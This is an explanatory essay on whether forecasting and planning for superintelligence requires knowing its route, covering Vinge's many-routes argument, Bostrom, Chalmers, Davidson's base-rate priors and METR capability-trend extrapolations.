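# Whether the route to superintelligence must be known to forecast its arrival and plan for it

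## What the question asks

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds, or large human organisations, across almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet, but researchers have proposed several routes: scaling up today's AI, inventing a new kind of AI, setting many AI systems to work together, copying a human brain into software, or raising the intelligence of people themselves. Nobody knows which will succeed. The question is whether anyone needs to know in order to estimate when superintelligence will arrive or to prepare for it.

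Both answers are intuitively plausible. One view is that the arrival date depends on how much work remains, which nobody can measure without knowing the design. The other is that a forecaster can rely on factors common to most routes, such as cheaper computing, or on there being many routes, since if one fails, another may still succeed.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement over dates to different definitions of what is being forecast. Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise lists using the same words to forecast very different things among fourteen common mistakes. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Sarma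 and colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The terms

Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he had defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition explicitly covers any implementation, whether a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not count them as intellects, and they do many other things worse than a single brain, such as holding a conversation in real time.

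*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough illustration, the paper describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague because it treats intelligence as a continuum. Its reference point is the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight.

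Which routes can lead to superintelligence depends on which of these definitions is used. An economy of AI systems that outperformed every human organisation would meet the DeepMind standard, but would meet Bostrom's definition only if it counted as an intellect.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, about as well as they do it. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at the median person's ability, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since present systems already are. Some other definitions include a route to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues list one that defines AGI by its ability to automate nearly all AI research, which already specifies how progress would continue afterwards.

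Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which found that most newcomers misunderstood it, perhaps because the comparison resembles talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*, drawing on work by the researcher Matthijs Maas, explains that the definition is mainly about the AI's effects on society rather than its architecture. A forecaster can therefore say clearly what they are predicting without saying how it will be built.

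A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates the book, gave a very wide one: human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and each possibility deserved some real credence. The date depends heavily on which level is stated. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

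Takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and its speed can be measured in different ways. According to Sarma and colleagues, Bostrom's book calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. The two measures can give different results if a laboratory's systems improve quickly before the laboratory releases them.

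### Three levels at which to describe a route

The question of which route to superintelligence will succeed can be answered with "AI" or, more specifically, with "a large neural network that rewrites its own training code". It helps to separate three levels of detail.

The coarsest is the kind of technology. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists his five kinds: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software copy of it), biological enhancement of human cognition, interfaces between brains and computers, and networks and organisations of people and machines. Writers often use the term "intelligence amplification" for methods that raise human intelligence, whether through biology, tools, interfaces or networks.

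Of these five routes, Bostrom thought brain interfaces unlikely to yield superintelligence and thought biological enhancement might yield a weak form of it, according to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. He also expected cleverer people and better organisations to speed up work on AI and emulation, so superintelligence could arrive by one route largely because of progress on another. Specialists have disagreed sharply about the routes. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on AGI included whole brain emulation, compared with none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI.

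Within AI, the next level is the paradigm, a family of methods. The current paradigm trains large neural networks on data and then refines them by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and receives a score. A future paradigm might use a different architecture or learn in a way nobody has yet worked out.

The last level is the process that carries progress past human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four such processes: further scaling, new methods, collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Several may operate at once. New methods appear both here and at the level of the paradigm because the two levels cover different periods. One paradigm might produce human-level AI, and a different one might drive progress after that.

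A person can be confident about one of these levels but ignorant about another. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was sure of the process but left the technology open. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still greater intelligence on ever shorter time scales, whether it began in a computer, a network, a human–computer interface or an improved human brain. The forecasters whom Sarma and colleagues call "paradigm shift advocates" are sure of the technology but not the paradigm. They expect AGI to come from AI that builds on today's neural networks, but their views on what must be added range from a few targeted inventions to a radical departure. Genewein and colleagues are fairly confident about the paradigm but leave the process open. They call the likely form of human-level AI "more concrete than ever", though not certain,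 and do not claim to know which of their four processes would contribute most once AI reaches human level.

So the statement that nobody knows the route is incomplete unless it specifies a level of detail. Someone who has ruled out brain emulation knows something about the route but may still have no idea whether present methods will suffice.

### Four things to forecast

A forecaster may want to know whether superintelligence will arrive, when, how fast the final stage of development will be, or how dangerous the result will be. Confidence about one of these does not justify confidence about the others.

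Bostrom's 2014 article for The Conversation, for example, answers all four questions with different degrees of confidence. He thought human-level machine intelligence very likely if scientific and technological progress continued. He had no strong opinion on the date, but cited a survey of AI researchers that gave even odds by 2050 and advised allowing for a lot of uncertainty on either side of that. He expected superintelligence shortly afterwards. On danger, he preferred some routes to others because their builders would better understand what they were making. Yet he described the way to human-level machines as "shrouded in mystery". Not knowing the route made him less sure of the date, but hardly less sure that such machines would eventually arrive.

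The philosopher David Chalmers pulled the first three apart more formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs in steps:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
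3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step assumes that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A critic can therefore accept that each machine will come but reject the timing, or accept the first premise but reject the next. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

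It is useful to separate reaching human-level intelligence from going beyond it because a route may achieve the first but not the second. In a 2009 talk, Chalmers said that runaway growth in intelligence requires an "extendible method" (reported in The New Atlantis, 2009). *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* explains this as a method whose improvement yields more intelligent systems, and offers programming an AGI as a candidate, since all known software seems open to improvement. Chalmers did not think brain emulation qualified. A perfect copy of a human brain would have human-level intelligence, and improving the copying technique would not make the copy more intelligent. Forecasters who learned that emulation was about to succeed could therefore infer a good deal about when machines will reach human-level intelligence, but little from that alone about when superintelligence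 will arrive.

It is also coherent to warn that superintelligence is dangerous without saying when it will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, distinguish "easy calls and hard calls" in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They claim to know that smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous but decline to say when it will come. They compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not give a date for the first bomb. Many people dispute that the danger is an easy call.

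### When knowledge of the route matters

Knowing the route to superintelligence matters to a decision if different routes imply different dates or different best actions, and if someone can learn the route early enough to act on it. This is a question about what decision theorists call the value of information. A fact has no such value to a person who would make the same choice whatever it turned out to be, or who learns it only after choosing.

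Beliefs about the paradigm seem to meet the condition about dates and actions. Sarma and colleagues match each belief to a forecast and a policy:

| Belief about current AI methods | AGI expected | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent investment in safety; preparation for rapid change |
| In need of targeted innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity; monitoring of key indicators |
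| Fundamentally limited | 2050s or later | Governance of narrow AI; avoiding the costs of over-preparation |

The rows are simplified types, and the table shows what follows from each belief without giving any reason to hold it. Still, a government that knew which belief was true would have reason to act differently.

Learning the route in time is harder. Sarma and colleagues would look for the answer in the next generation of training runs, those costing $10 billion or more, and check whether the resulting models can handle genuinely new kinds of problems. The policy is most urgent if current methods are sufficient, but in that case AGI might follow the evidence closely, leaving the least time to find out. The RAND researchers warn that clarity "may arrive too late to act on".

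The test can give different results for different people. In 2014 Bostrom urged mathematicians to start on the control problem (ensuring that superintelligent agents are safe and beneficial) however much time was available. A mathematician who takes that advice gains little from a better forecast of the arrival date. But a funder deciding whether to pay for brain scanning has a direct interest in whether emulation will come first. There may still be reason to act when the route cannot be learnt in time, since Ord's list of mistakes also includes treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

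### The main answers

Vinge held that having several possible routes to superintelligence is a reason to be confident it will arrive. Forecasters who use expert surveys, prediction markets and extrapolated trends produce dates without first settling how superintelligence will be built. Yudkowsky (2021) replies in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that one can predict AGI "eventually" without knowing its design, but cannot predict its date. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Scott Alexander discusses in his essay *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimates how much computing one route would need and derives a timeline from the cost. Bostrom thought in 2014 that the route deserves attention because some routes are safer than others, even if nobody can say which will come first. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several possible futures. The Machine Intelligence Research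 Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, concludes in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that policymakers who want to prevent superintelligence must act before anyone can be sure how much time is left.

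## Vinge's argument that many routes make arrival likely

Vinge presented the essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Near the beginning, he listed several ways science might create greater-than-human intelligence and remarked in a parenthesis that having several was "another reason for having confidence" that it would happen. He did not develop the point or attach a probability to it. Most of his case rests on a trend in computer hardware, which he also used to predict the date.

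### The steps of the essay

Vinge listed four routes:

- AI: a computer becomes superhumanly intelligent.
- Networks: a large computer network and its users "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces: people work so closely with computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology: science improves the natural human intellect.

He then noted that AI, networks and interfaces all depend on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved very steadily for decades, and from that trend he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge gave specific dates so that his own deadline could not keep moving, saying he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

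A hardware trend predicts only computing power, so the forecast also needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that at a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, is nearly the same as Vinge's window, so it leaves little time for software. Vinge expected writing the software to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and he thought machines would probably reach human level only once their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware had matched the brain near the end of Moravec's range, superintelligence would have come after 2030.

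Vinge borrowed the next step of his argument, the runaway, from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper grew out of talks Good gave in 1962 and 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

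Good's argument begins with a machine. Vinge needed it to apply to greater-than-human intelligence of any kind for all four routes to end in a runaway, and he used it that way. The argument does not obviously carry over. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, an online reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, one reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. Others replied that even an extraordinarily clever person could not be an expert in every field at once, and that creating a greater mind might take resources such a person lacked.

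Vinge also argued that if the event can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he wrote, that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. The number of routes supports this argument, although he did not make the connection. A government might be able to identify and stop an AI project, but it would have more trouble stopping work on networks and interfaces, because most of the people doing that work, Vinge thought, did not recognise what it might lead to.

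He called that work intelligence amplification and thought it very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so building on the human mind should be easier than understanding it well enough to reproduce it in a machine. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. He thought the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest of all the projects he listed.

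### What could block the routes

Vinge did not think the arrival of superintelligence was certain, and he discussed several ways it might fail to happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines. Searle's objection is that a computer does not understand anything just by running a program. A critic could accept that and still expect machines to outperform people at every task, which is all that superintelligence requires. Penrose's objection threatens Vinge's forecast more, because he held that human mathematicians can do things no computation can. Participants at the 1992 workshop mostly rejected such arguments.

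They disagreed much more about the power of the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people generally assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power grew tenfold every seven years, for example, the smaller gap would close in about 2013 and the larger in about 2062.

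Vinge thought that a very large gap might prevent the event rather than just delay it. Engineers would need to automate more and more of their design work to keep improving hardware. If they could not, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never begin.

Vinge later decided that he had missed the strongest objection, which is that people might have all the computing power they needed and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He raised it in comments from 2003 that accompany a reprint of the essay, and summed it up in a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in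 hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. When Vinge used the same logarithmic law in 1998, he admitted that he had no quantitative meaning for "effectiveness" and was not claiming that the law was true.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined how such a failure might spread. The Singularity was his name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the unrecognisable world that would follow. In his scenario, ever more ambitious software projects fail. Customers stop demanding better hardware because nobody can exploit it, and manufacturers slow down although they face no physical barrier. Research in materials science then stagnates, partly because it lacks better computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

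A failure of that kind would damage several routes at once. In the 2003 comments, Vinge also corrected his original statement about hardware, saying that the biological route also depends indirectly on it.

### How much several routes add

Routes are independent if the success or failure of one gives no information about the others. In that case, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failure:

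P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Vinge gave no probabilities, so the following figures are invented. If AI has a 30 per cent chance of success, and networks, interfaces and biology have 10 per cent each, all four fail with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.51. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 49 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for AI alone.

Now suppose that AI, networks and interfaces all need a hardware improvement that has only a 40 per cent chance of happening, while each route keeps the same overall chance as before. AI can succeed only if the hardware improves, so its chance of success if that happens must be 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75 per cent. For networks and interfaces, the chance is 25 per cent each. Even with the improvement, all three fail with probability 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.14, so the overall chance that at least one of them succeeds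 is 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.34. Including biology, which does not need the hardware in this version, raises the chance of at least one success to 41 per cent.

The routes could be more closely related than that. Perhaps a network or an interface can become superhuman only by containing an AI that is already superhuman. Networks and interfaces would then succeed only where AI does, so the total would be the 37 per cent that AI and biology give together.

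| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All four are independent | 49 per cent |
| AI, networks and interfaces need the same hardware | 41 per cent |
| Networks and interfaces succeed only where AI does | 37 per cent |
| All four need the same hardware | 36 per cent |
| AI is the only route | 30 per cent |

The chance that at least one route succeeds cannot exceed the chance of meeting a requirement that all the routes share. If they all depend on hardware with a 40 per cent chance of arriving, a hundred more routes that need it cannot raise the total above 40 per cent. The argument matters most to people who think each route doubtful, because it adds little when one route is already likely to succeed. If AI alone had a 90 per cent chance, the other three would raise the total only to 93 per cent, even if all were independent.

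The estimate also depends on how one counts the routes. Somebody who gave a single 30 per cent route two names and treated them as independent would raise the estimated chance of arrival from 30 to 51 per cent without any new evidence. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) revised his earlier list, removing the separate entry for biology and adding "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. By this time he regarded the breadth of the list as "one of the strongest arguments" for the event, and he thought it covered the work of hundreds of thousands of serious researchers. But he also described the developments as "concurrent and interacting", which is a reason not to multiply their chances of failure as though they were independent.

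### Bostrom's version

Bostrom makes the same argument at the end of the chapter on routes in his 2014 book. *SRG 4* summarizes him as saying that because there are many possible paths, "we can be more confident that we will get there eventually". If one path is blocked, people can still make progress on another.

His version is stronger than Vinge's because he examined how the routes' requirements differ. In his article for The Conversation, he wrote that brain emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. AI may well need an insight that nobody has had, so the lack of a good theory of intelligence could stop AI without stopping emulation. When routes fail for different reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds can be even higher than if they were independent. With the invented chances above, four routes that never succeeded in the same circumstances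 would give a total of 60 per cent, the sum of their individual chances. AI and emulation could both succeed in some circumstances, though, since both need powerful computers.

Progress on one route can also help another succeed. Bostrom argued in the book that biologically enhanced researchers might be able to build machine intelligence even if present researchers cannot. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats each route as a separate attempt.

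A reader of *SRG 4* objected that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." This reader thought that organisations could not become much more intelligent than they already are and that enhancement and interfaces have limits too, which leaves only emulations and AI. Another reader answered that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

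Bostrom's own analysis supports the objection on interfaces. He argued that extra data would hardly make a brain cleverer unless an implant also did most of the interpreting, and that an implant able to do so would already amount to AGI. Interfaces would then succeed only if AI does, as in the 37 per cent case. The objection shortens Bostrom's list considerably, but it does not affect his contrast between AI and emulation.

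Vinge made his confidence conditional, as Bostrom did by assuming continued scientific progress. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. A large enough war could end work on every route, however many there are.

Vinge was also wary of his own attraction to the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson invited criticism of Vinge's idea, which *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) records. In it, Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both desirable and almost inevitable. Vinge replied that he felt great sympathy with this view and that his sympathy ought to make him careful. He observed that many successful ideologies have paired "this is good" with "this is bound to happen", and that the pairing persuades people whether or not the claims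 are true, though he added that they sometimes are.

### Why the argument gives no date

The formula can produce a timeline if each pᵢ becomes the chance that a route has succeeded by a particular year. But the forecaster then needs a separate timeline for every route, and knowing the number of routes does not provide these timelines. Suppose four independent routes each have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding eventually and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030. The chance of superintelligence is then 99.99 per cent eventually but 19 per cent by 2030, so a forecaster who is almost certain that it will arrive may still reasonably doubt that it will arrive by any given date.

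Superintelligence arrives when the quickest route succeeds, so extra routes have some effect on timing. A forecaster who has considered only AI and then learns that emulation is also feasible should move the expected date earlier, by an amount that depends on how soon emulation could work.

Biological enhancement strengthens the case that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but it adds almost nothing to the chance of arrival by 2030. Bostrom's book treats such enhancement as clearly feasible, particularly through genetic selection of embryos. He estimated that the research would take five to ten years and widespread adoption another ten, and that the children would need twenty to twenty-five years to grow up. He therefore expected little effect on society before the middle of the century.

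Bostrom argued that the human brain is strong evidence that machine intelligence is possible, since it is a working example that engineers could copy. But it does not show when they will succeed, because nobody can predict the rate of discovery in brain science.

Vinge's window likewise came from the hardware trend, and he could have named the same years if AI had been the only route. Others who shared much of his reasoning chose very different dates. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 2010 Vinge said he still expected the event by 2030. Chalmers, who also took the intelligence explosion seriously, did not expect even human-level AI that soon.

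### Scenarios and symptoms

Vinge's later advice on how to think about the future does not depend on getting the date right. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computing specialists not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. This advice fits poorly with his 2030 deadline, which he had obtained by extrapolating a trend and which he kept defending.

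He offered four scenarios, three of which correspond to different futures for hardware:

- Computing collapses. Almost everything relies on semiconductor chips, so a single kind of failure could bring down the whole system.
- Progress levels off, and programmers spend the following centuries maintaining old software.
- Growth continues for long enough to produce greater-than-human intelligence.
- Governments use cheap, ubiquitous chips to enforce the law everywhere. Hardware needs to improve for only a few more years for this to be possible.

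Vinge admitted that such a list cannot cover every surprise. He hoped it would leave people more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future" would.

Vinge suggested in 1998 that the best symptom to watch was how people build very large software systems. He would bet on stagnation if they kept engineering them step by step so that every action was predictable, but he thought superhuman intelligence was probably on the way if they turned to unpredictable methods that resemble biology. He thought that in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would be another sign that superhuman intelligence was coming, as long as the jobs were disappearing and not moving to other industries. Spectacular software failures would point towards stagnation, though less reliably, because he expected some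 in either case.

These symptoms help to show whether superintelligence is coming, but most give little indication of which route will produce it, so a planner can use them without knowing the route. They are less useful if the last stage is very fast. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge described a "hard takeoff" that might take less than a hundred hours and give no obvious warning, and he thought it might be beyond any rational planning. If the transition took years, people would have more chance to notice the signs and respond.

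### The forecast in December 2026

Nobody has built superintelligence as of December 2026, and Vinge's window has four years left. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but the years since then count somewhat against him. Suppose someone in 2005 gave superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of arriving between 2006 and 2030, spread evenly over those 25 years, and left 10 per cent for later or never. After 21 years without it, 14.4 of the original 90 points remain, against the same 10 for later or never, so the chance that it arrives by 2030 has fallen to 59 per cent. This calculation is based only on the passage of time, and recent progress in AI is a reason to put the figure higher.

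So far, Vinge has been wrong about which route would be easier. AI has gone further towards superhuman ability than brain interfaces or biological enhancement. He seems to have changed his mind fairly early. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of the 2007 talk, Brand reports that Vinge expected AI to drive the transformation. The symptom Vinge described in 1998 has also appeared. Engineers train the leading systems on data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and neural networks were among the biological approaches he had in mind. Training also weakens the objection he came to think strongest, since it spares programmers much of the work of organising the parts by hand.

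A defender of Vinge could reply that amplification has happened as well. Vinge counted any improvement in people's access to information as amplification, and by that standard everyone who works with a capable AI system is an example. But that improvement comes from AI, so this kind of amplification does little to make superintelligence likely if the AI route fails.

Vinge's mistake about the route has not yet made his date wrong, because AI and amplification both relied on the hardware trend he used to derive it. A forecaster can evidently misjudge which technology will lead and still have a reasonable window, provided that the leading technologies depend on the same thing. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, Vinge's date will have been wrong, but that will not refute the argument from several routes, which never implied a date.

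## Forecasting methods that leave the route open

Vinge's argument gives a date only if each route already has a timeline. Forecasters have tried to date human-level AI without first settling how it will be built. They have used the time other ambitious research took, extended trends in what AI systems can do, asked experts, and given each route its own chance of success and combined the results. Most of these forecasts stop at human-level AI, so dating superintelligence also requires an estimate of how long the takeoff will last.

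All these methods still depend on assumptions about the route, although forecasters rarely state them.

### Base rates

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks what someone who has been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began as a field, should believe about the date of AGI. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about how the work is going.

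One simple method uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that AI research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI every year. Under the rule, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen one success and one failure. After n real failures, the count is one success in n + 2 trials, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, this gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036.

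Davidson rejects the result because the rule also implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year of research, and 91 per cent in the first ten. Ambitious projects almost never succeed that quickly. His repair is to keep the one imaginary success but add more imaginary failures. If f is the chance of success in the first year, one success must belong to 1/f imaginary trials. After n real failures there are 1/f + n trials in all, still with one success, so:

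Chance of success in the next year = 1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson's central estimate for f is 1/300. The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27 per cent. The chance of failing for ten years in a row is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, or 97.4 per cent. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 2.6 per cent.

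Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 per cent, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. A forecaster who began with f = 1/50 would have lowered it much more, from 2 to 0.83 per cent. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. Anyone who gives AGI a very low chance of arriving soon must have thought from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

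So nearly everything depends on f, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering and found that the median one took 75 years. After allowing for the fields that failed, which such a list leaves out, he arrived at 1/300, equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of success within a century. Notable mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. That figure has the best data behind it, but Davidson thought it the least relevant comparison. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thought f should be below about 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and accepted any value from 1/1000 to 1/100. Those values give a 0.9 to 5.6 per cent chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026.

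The calculation so far treats every year alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one trial. He took 4.3 per cent a year as normal growth for a research field, and about 11 per cent as the growth of AI research. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 then rises from 2.6 to about 5 per cent. The rise is less than two and a half times because this method also counts more failed trials in the past.

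He also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. To compare computing with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 7 per cent if that year's largest training run cost $100 million, and 13 per cent if it cost $100 billion. His central estimate of 15 per cent is higher than either because he gave half the weight to starting the count much later, when computing comparable with a brain first became affordable.

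| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine the three ways of counting, Davidson gave each a starting weight of 30 per cent and assigned the remaining 10 per cent to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted each weight according to how surprising 64 years of failure would be if that hypothesis were right. His overall estimate in 2021 was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates of between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

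The method depends on assumptions about the route, even though the person in isolation knows nothing about neural networks. Starting the clock in 1956 treats AGI as a product of the field of AI, so progress in brain scanning or genetics does not count. The choice of trial also implies a view of what drives progress. Someone who counts researcher-years assumes that human ideas bring AGI closer, while someone who counts computing assumes that larger systems do. Counting computing is therefore a claim about the paradigm, and it nearly quadruples the central estimate.

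Davidson's method is more robust to ignorance about how many steps AGI requires. He also tested models in which AGI requires a series of steps, so that the chance of success in the early years was close to zero. Their yearly chances began much lower than those from his own method, but after a few decades the two agreed within a factor of two, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps remain must allow that there may be only one.

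The method's main weakness is that it excludes all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the AI of that time was far from AGI. In December 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. He meant the result as a starting point to update with other evidence, which can change it by much more than its original value. Suppose, as an invented example, that the abilities of today's AI are 20 times more likely to appear in a world that will have AGI within ten years than in one that will not. The probability of AGI within ten years would then rise from 2.6 per cent to 35 per cent.

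### Capability trends

The best-known measure of how AI ability is growing comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it would have a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long the AI works.

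METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals the horizon h, that chance is one half whatever b is. This is an average, and results vary a good deal between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

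When it revised its set of tasks in January 2026, METR found that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports faster progress since then, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

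To extend the trend, a forecaster chooses a target and counts the doublings needed to reach it. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, which is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon in about 22 months, around September 2028. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in about 43 months, in June 2030.

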